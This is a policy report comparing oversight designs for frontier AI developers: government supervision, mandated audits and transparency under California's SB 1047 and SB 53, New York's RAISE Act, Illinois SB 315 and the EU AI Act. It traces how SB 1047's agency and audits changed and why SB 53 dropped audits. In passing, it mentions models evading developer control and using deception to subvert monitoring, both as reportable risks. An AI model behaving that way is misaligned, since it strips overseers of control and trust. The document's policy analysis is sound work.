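# Oversight designs in SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

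## What are the ways to oversee a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the artificial intelligence models that take the most computing power to build, the general-purpose systems people use as chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed bills meant to keep such models from contributing to a disaster. The laws enacted in the three states define the danger in almost the same words. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying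 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Under all of these laws, the developer does most of the safety work itself, running the tests and choosing the safeguards. Legislators have disagreed over who checks the developer: a government supervisor, an outside auditor, or the public reading what the developer discloses.

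### Why outsiders struggle to check safety claims

The company that built a model holds most of the evidence about it, including the weights (the numbers, set during training, that turn inputs into outputs), the test records, and every version that preceded the public one. It can also use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A member of the public can question the released product, but only with its safeguards on and only with the questions that person thinks to try. The answers are weak evidence of what a skilled and patient attacker could extract.

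The companies also hold much of the relevant technical expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice. A checker may therefore need the company's help to understand the data as well as to obtain it.

Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model performed on biological weapons tasks could help someone build a weapon. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it. Readers of a redacted document have little way to tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the developer.

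An honest developer can also be mistaken. SB 53 requires developers to report certain events, including a model using deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring. Legislators evidently thought a developer could lose track of what its model was doing, which would make even its sincere assurances less reliable.

### Three designs

In direct supervision, a public body itself demands information, examines models or practices, and orders changes. Bank regulators work roughly this way. This design gives one body the power to both inspect and enforce, and it depends on the government being able to hire qualified inspectors.

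Under a mandated third-party audit, the developer must have an independent outside party check it and report the findings, much like the yearly audit of a company's accounts. The auditor gets access to internal records but usually cannot order the developer to do anything, so the consequences of a bad report depend on how officials, customers and investors respond.

Under the transparency model, a developer must publish its safety plans and report incidents, but no outside body routinely checks that the plans and reports are true or adequate. That leaves the checking to whoever reads the documents, in practice researchers, journalists, competitors and the company's own employees. The state can still punish a developer that publishes nothing or publishes something false.

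Actual laws combine the three approaches. SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, but California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under it and the Attorney General can sue. Illinois legislators adopted the same template and added a yearly audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The EU's AI Act comes closest to direct supervision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers in California post their disclosures on a public website, while comparable disclosures under the EU act go directly to regulators.

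The labels are open to dispute. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies can verify what they claim. This arguably overstates the verification, because the statute provides for no routine inspection or audit. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as mandated transparency and calls that approach the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

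### The laws and their thresholds

Legislators used the amount of computation in training to decide which companies to cover. All of the state bills set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single arithmetic step such as one addition or multiplication. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, defined a large computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would reach the threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Actual training runs are slower than the theoretical speed, so they take longer. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for the most capable class, above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, which the same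 cluster would reach in about 28 hours.

Computation is a stand-in for capability. It is convenient for a statute because a company can estimate it before training begins, but a model's capabilities don't change in any particular way at 10^26 operations. California legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Outsiders also can't easily tell which developers have crossed the threshold. The act directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year and to aim for definitions that people outside the developer can verify.

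Most of the laws add a dollar threshold. SB 1047 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act applied only where the computing cost of training exceeded $100 million. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use revenue instead, defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The revenue line divides frontier developers into two tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, report critical safety incidents (the harms and losses of control that each law lists) to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The million-dollar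 penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

Gluck (2025) observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that a threshold based on training cost and one based on revenue can cover different companies. For example, a young, well-funded laboratory with few customers might spend $150 million training a frontier model and earn $50 million a year. It would have had the full duties under the original RAISE Act but would have only the lighter ones under the amended version.

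| Law | Dates | Coverage | Main design |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Legislature passed it in August 2024; governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Yearly audit, with a state board and suits by the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025 | Heaviest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Direct supervision by the European Commission's AI Office |
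| California SB 53 | Governor signed it on September 29, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Legislature passed it in June 2025; governor signed it on December 19, 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute, plus some smaller models derived from these | Transparency, with a ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk |
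| New York RAISE Act, amended | Governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same lines as SB 53 | Transparency, with a state office that can write rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it on July 6, 2026; takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028 | Same lines as SB 53 | Transparency plus a yearly audit |

New York has two rows because the governor signed the bill on the agreement that the legislature would then pass negotiated changes, a practice called a chapter amendment. The law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* traces the nine months from first passage to final signature. In Illinois, according to Wilson Sonsini, most provisions begin on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later.

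### Five questions for comparing any law

A label such as "audit" or "transparency" leaves out a good deal. Five questions bring out the rest.

1. Who writes the safety rules? Under SB 53 the developer does. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, from the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of unreleased weights, and leaves the substance of each to the company. A legislature or regulator could set a minimum standard instead.

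2. Who checks compliance? It may be civil servants, auditors, or nobody in particular. Whistleblower protections, which SB 53 and SB 315 both contain, turn employees into an irregular fourth kind of checker.

3. Who chooses and pays the checker? In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, the developer does both. Legislators forbade either party to hold a financial interest in the other, and forbade the developer to make payment depend on the result. An auditor who would like the contract again next year still has a reason to be agreeable. A public supervisor does not have that particular problem, even where the industry bears the cost, as it does under New York's amended act through a levy on large developers.

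4. Who sees the findings? The full record may stop at the auditor or the regulator while the public gets a redacted copy. Wider publication lets more people spot errors, at some risk to security and trade secrets.

5. Who can order a change or impose a penalty? These are different powers. A fine punishes a past breach, while an order can stop a release. Under SB 53 only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to be liable, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

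### One claim under each design

Suppose that a developer publishes the following plan. Before releasing a model, it will recruit volunteers with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and set everyone a written exercise that stands in for the planning of a biological weapon. If the group with the model scores no more than 20 points higher out of 100, the company will treat the risk as acceptable. It runs the test, finds a gap of 12 points, and releases the model with a statement that it tested for help with biological weapons and found the risk acceptable. (The figures are invented.)

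Under the transparency model, outsiders can read the plan, a summary of the result, and a note on how far third-party evaluators took part. They can argue that 20 points is too generous, if the company has published the number, but they cannot confirm the 12. If the company made that figure up, it has broken SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements, but the Attorney General needs some reason to investigate, such as a tip from an employee. If the company instead reported a poorly designed test in good faith, and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances, it has not broken the ban.

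With a mandated audit, an outside auditor reads the unredacted records. She might discover that the volunteers used a version of the model from three weeks before release, and that the company trained it further afterward, although the plan promised a test of the final version. Under the Illinois act, her report would describe any such material deviation and the company's explanation for it. The company would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty because the company had failed to follow its own framework. If the versions had matched, she would have reported compliance, even if she disagreed with the 20-point line.

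A supervisor with full powers could demand the same records and commission a second test, with trained biologists instead of novices and with the model's refusals switched off. If the results were bad, it could order stronger safeguards or a delay. This requires an agency with the staff to design such a test. Without such staff, the supervisor would end up reading the company's summary, as the public does.

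### Compliance and adequacy

In this example, testing the wrong version is a failure of compliance, because the company did not follow its own plan. Setting the threshold at 20 points, or relying on novices and a written exercise, may be a failure of adequacy, because a company could follow the plan fully and still release a dangerous model.

Auditing whether a developer complied with its plan takes different skills from assessing whether the plan is adequate. A compliance auditor needs complete records and a plan specific enough to check them against. Assessing adequacy requires judging whether a test would have revealed the danger if it existed, and deciding how much risk is tolerable, which is partly a political question.

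Checking only whether a company complies with its own plan gives it a reason to keep the plan vague, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test on a particular version. Apparently to prevent this, SB 1047 would have required developers to state their commitments objectively and in enough detail for a third party to readily determine whether they had been kept.

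Audit proposals in the United States have mostly been framed as checks on compliance. In July 2025, when SB 53 still contained an audit clause, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the clause was meant to assess companies' compliance with their own safety protocols. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) similarly describes the Illinois audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The Illinois act also requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer uses third parties to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards. This concerns the adequacy of the safeguards rather than compliance, but the developer decides how much of that work to commission.

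SB 1047 is harder to classify. Its auditors would also have checked "compliance", but the section they checked against required the developer to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against mass-casualty harms. To certify that, an auditor would have had to form some opinion on whether a 20-point line was reasonable.

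## What happened to the agency and the auditors in SB 1047?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill centered on a new state agency and gave outside auditors almost no role. Legislators amended it ten times over the next six and a half months. By the end of August, they had removed the agency and required a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, for stated reasons that had little to do with either change.

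### The Frontier Model Division as first proposed

The first text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have placed the agency, the Frontier Model Division, inside the Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's computer projects.

Developers would have dealt with the Division before training a model. The first text required a developer to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability or coming close to one. A hazardous capability was the ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes others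 might make to the model after training.

A developer that could make the determination would have sent the Division a certification explaining its basis, under penalty of perjury. An executive who knowingly certified something false could have been prosecuted. In return, the developer would have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not make the determination would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which later laws call a frontier AI framework. The Division would have received a copy, and any revision within ten business days. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed a certification of compliance. It would have described the model's hazardous capabilities and the results of testing, and included the developer's own assessment of the risk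 that it could follow its protocol fully and still fail to prevent harm.

By April the bill also made some allowance for honest mistakes. A developer whose safety determination was wrong in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

The Division would mainly have read the yearly certifications, published a summary of its findings, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to it within 72 hours, and it would have published anonymized versions of those reports. It would also have hosted confidential meetings where companies could compare safety practices, advised on when an AI event might justify a state of emergency, and drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits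 by people an AI model had injured. It would have accredited outside organizations to certify that developers followed its standards, but developers would not have had to use one. The bill's first version required only that they conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate".

The Division's greatest power was to issue guidance. A developer that could not make a safety determination had to implement all "covered guidance", which included any guidance the Division issued. The developer's protocol also had to meet any further criteria the Division set in guidance. The Division could therefore have written something close to binding safety rules without going through the formal process for regulations.

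The Division's powers of investigation were much weaker. It could ask for extra information in the yearly certification, but the first version of the bill gave it no authority to search a company's records, test a model, impose a fine or order a change. Only the Attorney General could act against a developer, by suing. A court could then order the company to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Division was an incomplete form of direct supervision because it could set standards but would have relied mostly on companies to report whether they met them.

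The Division would have charged developers fees, including one for submitting a certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would have gone into a dedicated fund, which the Division could not spend until the Legislature appropriated it, so legislators could still have underfunded the Division in any year's budget.

### The summer changes

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1. The largest changes to its oversight system before August came at its first Assembly hearing, on June 18. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that internal corporate governance would not be enough to overcome those incentives. The committee proposed strengthening the outside checks.

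The committee moved the Division from the Department of Technology to that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency, where it would answer to a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, subject to Senate confirmation, with one each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one. The amendments also abolished the exemption for models that a developer judged safe, so every developer of a model above the threshold would have to certify its compliance.

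The committee also added a mandatory audit. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a model. The committee said the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI", which was accurate in that a private auditor would have issued the certificate. But a developer could not have lawfully released a model without an accredited auditor's approval.

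That version of the audit lasted about two weeks. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on July 3, no longer required a certificate before release. It instead required developers to hire an auditor once a year from 2028 and attach the latest report to their yearly certification. An unfavorable report would have alerted the Division but not blocked the release. Legislators also removed auditor accreditation, leaving the Division to publish guidance on good auditing practice.

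By then, developers had to "consider" the Division's guidance, whereas the first text had required many of them to implement it. In exchange, legislators had given the Division formal power to update by regulation the amount of computation that brought a model under the bill, though it could not change the $100 million cost threshold. The penalty of perjury now expressly covered the yearly certification and a separate one due within 30 days of a model's first release.

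By July, the Division had already lost much of its influence over safety standards, but it was still the only public body required to read every covered developer's submissions.

### The August amendments

Wiener accepted a much larger set of changes in mid-August, as the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains them most fully. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill, so he was describing his own side's concessions.

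According to Calvin, the amendments removed the Division in response to "stakeholders who worried about excessive institutional overhead". He did not name the stakeholders or quantify the overhead. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credited Anthropic with many of the changes at this stage and linked them to the company's letter offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. Crouse (2024), in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, gave the company similar prominence. Neither account establishes that removing the Division was Anthropic's idea.

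Three of the Division's duties survived, and the Government Operations Agency took them over. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the agency had to:

- issue regulations updating the computing thresholds;
- issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, which developers had to consider but not necessarily follow;
- issue binding regulations for auditors, to secure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits.

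The Board had to approve all three before they took effect.

Calvin described these as the Division's three most important responsibilities. He arguably left out the most important one, the yearly review of developers' certifications. Under the final text, developers would have sent a yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General, who would have had no duty to review, summarize or publish anything about it. The final text also dropped the publication of anonymized incident reports, the fees and the dedicated fund, so the agency would have had to pay for its new work from the ordinary state budget.

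Removing the Division shifted some oversight to the public. Calvin noted that the July text had required developers to send the Division their full protocols and audit reports. The amended bill instead required them to publish redacted versions and let the Attorney General see the originals on request. Researchers and journalists could have read redacted versions of documents that only the state would have received under the July text, but the state would have had to ask for the full versions.

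The Board grew from five members to nine. The governor's appointees would now include experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, alongside the members from industry and the open-source community. The Speaker would appoint two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would choose the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated, so the industry member would have had to come from a company below the threshold or give up any stake in one above it. Members were not to take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at will, which might have made it hard for them to stay independent.

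Legislators also changed the standard developers had to meet. Under the July text, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties or comparable disasters. The text specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which Calvin defined as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. He pointed out that it is the most common standard in existing injury law. The change shifted the test from confidence in the outcome to the company's conduct. Mowshowitz, who supported the amended bill, called the new standard more relaxed.

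To help courts apply it, legislators listed four considerations in the bill: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated its risks. Most of these had begun as factors for the Division's model jury instructions. The comparison with other developers would have made a careless company look bad if its competitors were careful, but not if the whole industry was careless.

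The August amendments also weakened enforcement. The bill no longer imposed the penalty of perjury, and Calvin wrote that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would apply instead. The July text would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onward, but the new text allowed one only if the violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments also removed full shutdown and deletion of a model from the court orders listed in the bill.

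| | February 7 text | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | The Division, under a five-member Board | Government Operations Agency, with approval by a nine-member Board |
| Yearly statement of compliance | To the Division | To the Division, under penalty of perjury | To the Attorney General, with no new criminal penalty |
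| State safety guidance | Binding on developers without a safety determination | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it |
| Outside audit | Optional | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| State's role in audits | Accrediting outside certifiers | Guidance on good practice | Binding regulations |
| Source of money | Fees on developers | Fees on developers | No dedicated source |

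These concessions did not satisfy the organized opposition. In a coalition letter later that month, CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, acknowledged that the amendments touched on some concerns, including the penalty of perjury, but complained that they left the vast majority of the bill's core problems in place. It singled out liability, arguing that the bill held developers responsible for harm that other people caused with models built on theirs. That objection would have applied with or without a new state agency.

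Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine while the changes weakened the bill. Plural Policy, a site that tracks state legislation, records votes of 11 to 3 in the Appropriations Committee, 48 to 16 in the full Assembly, and 30 to 9 when the Senate agreed to the Assembly's version. Removing the Division also did not clearly change the bill's reputation for creating bureaucracy. A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still summarized SB 1047 as a bill that would have created a new state agency.

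### Why the audits moved from 2028 to 2026

Over the same period, legislators brought the start of the audits forward by two years, from January 1, 2028 in the July 3 text to January 1, 2026 in the August 22 text and the final version. The date most likely changed in the August 19 text, which carried the Appropriations Committee's amendments and was the only version between July 3 and August 22.

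The reason for the earlier start date is less clear. Calvin described two changes to auditing, the binding regulations and new penalties for auditors, but did not mention the date. That is a little surprising, since the earlier start was one of the few August changes that made the bill more demanding.

Two explanations fit the texts, though both are guesses. The first is that legislators had less reason to delay audits until 2028 once they dropped accreditation in July. Under the June text, the Division would have needed time to write accreditation standards and approve auditors before anyone could obtain a certificate. The second is that audits had to make up for the loss of the Division. With no public body reading developers' certifications every year, an auditor would have been the only outsider regularly required to examine a company's unredacted records. Starting audits in 2026 also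 matched the date from which the Attorney General could seek the largest penalties.

However, the Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027 to issue its first regulations for auditors, so under the new date the first year of audits could have taken place without regulations. Legislators may have decided that a year of improvised audits was better than no audits, or they may have failed to reconcile the two dates in a hurried month.

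### One audit cycle under the final text

Suppose Newsom had signed the bill, and a company had spent $200 million on computing power for a model it released in March 2026.

Within 30 days of the release, the company would have sent the Attorney General its first statement of compliance. Its chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have had to sign it and explain how they had checked that it was true. During the year, the company would also have had to hire an auditor. Under the California Legislature's final text, the developer "retains" the auditor, so the company would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid for the audit. The text itself did not bar an auditor from owning shares in the company or selling it other services. Legislators left the details of independence to the agency's regulations.

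In the first year, the auditor's only standard would have been "best practices for auditors", which the bill did not define. From 2027 the auditor would have had to follow the regulations too.

The developer would have had to give the auditor whatever unredacted materials the work required. The clause mentions only materials, so it is unclear whether an auditor could have insisted on using the model or running new tests on it. The bill also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, which would have let an auditor look for flaws in the method by reading the records.

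The audit covered every duty in the bill's main section. For many of these, compliance was a matter of fact. An auditor could have established whether the company could shut the model down, had implemented its protocol as written, had reviewed it that year, and had reported incidents within 72 hours.

Other duties called for judgment. The same section required companies to take reasonable care and banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor who certified full compliance was therefore also certifying that the company had been right to release the model. A cautious auditor might have avoided that question by confirming only that the company had a process for deciding what was reasonable. The agency's regulations could have specified how much auditors had to assess.

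The report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the company had taken to comply;
- any failures to comply, with recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for compliance had enough authority;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The company would then have received the report, published a redacted version and sent that version to the Attorney General. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law made confidential. The bill set no deadline for publication. The Attorney General could ask for the full report, which was exempt from public-records requests. The company had to keep a copy for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward.

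Calvin argued that auditing would help ensure that companies used redactions appropriately. This was plausible for the safety protocol, since the auditor could compare the published version with the original. It was less plausible for the audit report, because the company would redact it after the auditor had finished. Unless the Attorney General asked for the unredacted report, perhaps nobody outside the company would have checked those redactions until the next year's audit.

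The bill did not require auditors to contact the Attorney General directly, even after finding a serious violation. It did forbid them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, and it allowed the Attorney General to seek penalties from an auditor who did, up to a total of $10 million for related violations.

The clause that set these penalties was badly drafted. It was meant to single out the ban on misrepresentation, but it cited the paragraph on publishing the report instead. It also tied the $50,000 limit for a first violation to the section on operators of computing clusters, leaving the limit for an auditor's first violation unclear. Elsewhere, the bill required auditors to follow regulations issued under a subdivision that dealt with computing thresholds. These mistakes probably would not have stopped the audit system from working, because a separate part of the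 penalty clause covered auditors who broke the rules intentionally or recklessly. But they suggest that legislators wrote the audit provisions quickly.

If an audit report had found a violation that harmed nobody and posed no imminent threat, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply, but could not have sought the bill's main civil penalty. If the same failure had led to serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation ($20 million in this example) and 30% ($60 million) for a later one. The company might also have owed damages. An earlier audit report warning of the problem would have been powerful evidence that the company had not taken reasonable care, so a company might have acted on a bad report well before any lawsuit.

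### What the veto rejected

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His veto message mentions the Board of Frontier Models once, in an opening description of the bill, as a state entity that would oversee the development of large models. He doesn't criticize the board or discuss the audits.

His main objection was that the bill selected models for regulation by their cost and the number of computations used to develop them, rather than by the risks they posed. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, more specialized models might be just as dangerous.

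He also argued that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Newsom accepted much of the case for a law. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, and said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. Taken literally, his criticism of the thresholds is an argument for covering more models, which is compatible with an agency, audits, or both.

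The veto message, then, did not reject either the agency or the auditors. But it may not give Newsom's full reasons. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, keeps the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for large companies, so it is just as open to the complaint that a small, specialized model could be dangerous. The two bills differ more obviously in what they demanded, since SB 53 has no Board, no compulsory audit and no general duty to take reasonable care.

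Newsom may have objected to the combination of strict duties and a crude threshold, and accepted the threshold once the duties were lighter. That would reconcile the two decisions, and the veto message's complaint about strict standards offers some support for it. But the message doesn't specify which standards were too strict. The audits and the Board are two candidates, and the bill's liability for critical harms, which the trade associations had criticized in August, is at least as likely.

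Newsom sought expert advice on what a law should contain, rather than asking legislators to fix particular clauses. He convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draw up a framework for regulating such models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

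## Why did SB 53 require disclosure rather than audits?

SB 53 contained an audit requirement for less than two months in the summer of 2025. Legislators adopted the argument for audits from the experts Newsom had called in after vetoing SB 1047, then dropped the requirement as one of many concessions to the bill's opponents.

### What Newsom's experts recommended

Three scholars led the expert group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out the group's conclusions as eight principles in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill.

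The "trust but verify" idea began with this group. Under it, the state would require developers to publish what they know about their models, and an independent party could check it. To show how little companies were publishing, the group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their disclosures. The developers averaged 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing measures against them.

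The group did not think publication was enough. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, called transparency "often insufficient" without some means of verification, and third-party risk assessment "essential". The main reason was that developers can disclose only what they know, and the group thought they could not fully understand such a new and fast-moving technology alone. Even an honest report that included everything a developer knew could therefore miss a serious risk.

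The outside assessment described in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy was not quite an audit. The report distinguishes between testing by the developer, by contractors it hires, and by third parties with no commercial or contractual ties to it. It values third parties for their independence, their varied backgrounds and their number, since thousands of people are willing to look for flaws in a model. But companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The report therefore discusses a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest.

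An auditor whom the developer selects and pays is at least as similar to the contractor in this scheme as to the independent third party. The group mentioned that certified auditors could receive information too sensitive to publish, and it used the history of other industries as a general argument for auditing. But it did not specify who should hire an auditor, how often, or what standard the auditor should apply. Supporters of a light disclosure law and supporters of compulsory audits both cited the report.

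### The audit clause of July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. By the time the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on July 16, it required safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports from the largest developers, but no audits. The committee considered this a gap between the bill and the experts' report. It compared developers assessing themselves to students grading their own exams, and concluded that the bill's aims would "necessarily require third-party verification", which Wiener agreed to add.

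Under the committee's amendment, an independent auditor would have examined each large developer every year from 2030. The developer would have had to give the auditor everything needed to determine whether it had complied with its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its safety practices. An auditor could therefore have criticized a company for promising too little of substance to check, which an audit of compliance alone would not allow.

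The public would have learned less from SB 53's proposed audit requirement than from SB 1047's, which would have made developers publish redacted audit reports. Under the SB 53 proposal, developers would have kept the full report and sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days. The Attorney General would have included that summary in a yearly public report.

The committee chose 2030 because few auditors existed. Commenters on the experts' draft in March had pointed to the lack of evaluation standards, the immature science of measuring what models can do, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. The committee accepted this but argued that governments can create a market where ordinary demand does not. A legal requirement with a four-year delay would have given firms a reason to enter the business and time to prepare.

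### What legislators removed by September

The text that the same committee considered on September 11 had no audit clause. Legislators had also cut much of what surrounded it.

| | After the July hearing | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change the definition of a large developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
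| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclosure about outside testers | Results, access, independence and restrictions on what they could say | Extent of their involvement |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

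The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave one reason for all of these changes, "to address opposition concerns". It did not say who had objected to audits or why, and it made no argument against them itself. It noted that the deleted clause had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation.

The shortage of auditors can't fully explain the deletion, because the 2030 start date already gave the field time to grow. If the field had still been too small in 2029, legislators could have postponed the requirement again. It seems more likely that supporters traded the clause away in negotiations, losing little in the short run because nobody would have had to conduct an audit for four years.

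The concessions didn't visibly win over the organized opposition. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, opposed the bill in July and were still on record against it in September. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies still opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned, however, that some groups may not have had time to react to the new text. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure where SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates". According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate approved the final text on September 13 by 29 votes to 8. It had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. The concessions may have mattered most to Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, but that is a guess.

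The increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million is hard to explain as a response to the Chamber of Commerce's coalition, which objected to any threshold based on company size. The coalition quoted the experts' warning that small companies can build influential and risky models, with the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the example. A higher threshold made that problem worse, but it did serve the committee's aim, stated in July, of sparing startups.

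Removing the Attorney General's power to update the definitions made the law slower to adapt. In July, the committee wanted someone to have the power to update the law's coverage by regulation, because developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, the final version replaced this power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. Legislators will have to pass a new bill to put those recommendations into effect.

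Some advocates considered the loss of audits the law's central weakness. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objected that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

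This objection is right about the text, but the audit clause would not have required any audits before 2030. Keeping it would have affected the supply of auditors sooner, because a firm deciding in 2026 whether to train staff for this work would have known that the largest developers would soon be legally required to buy it.

### What a developer must do

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The duties begin before any particular model exists, with the frontier AI framework.

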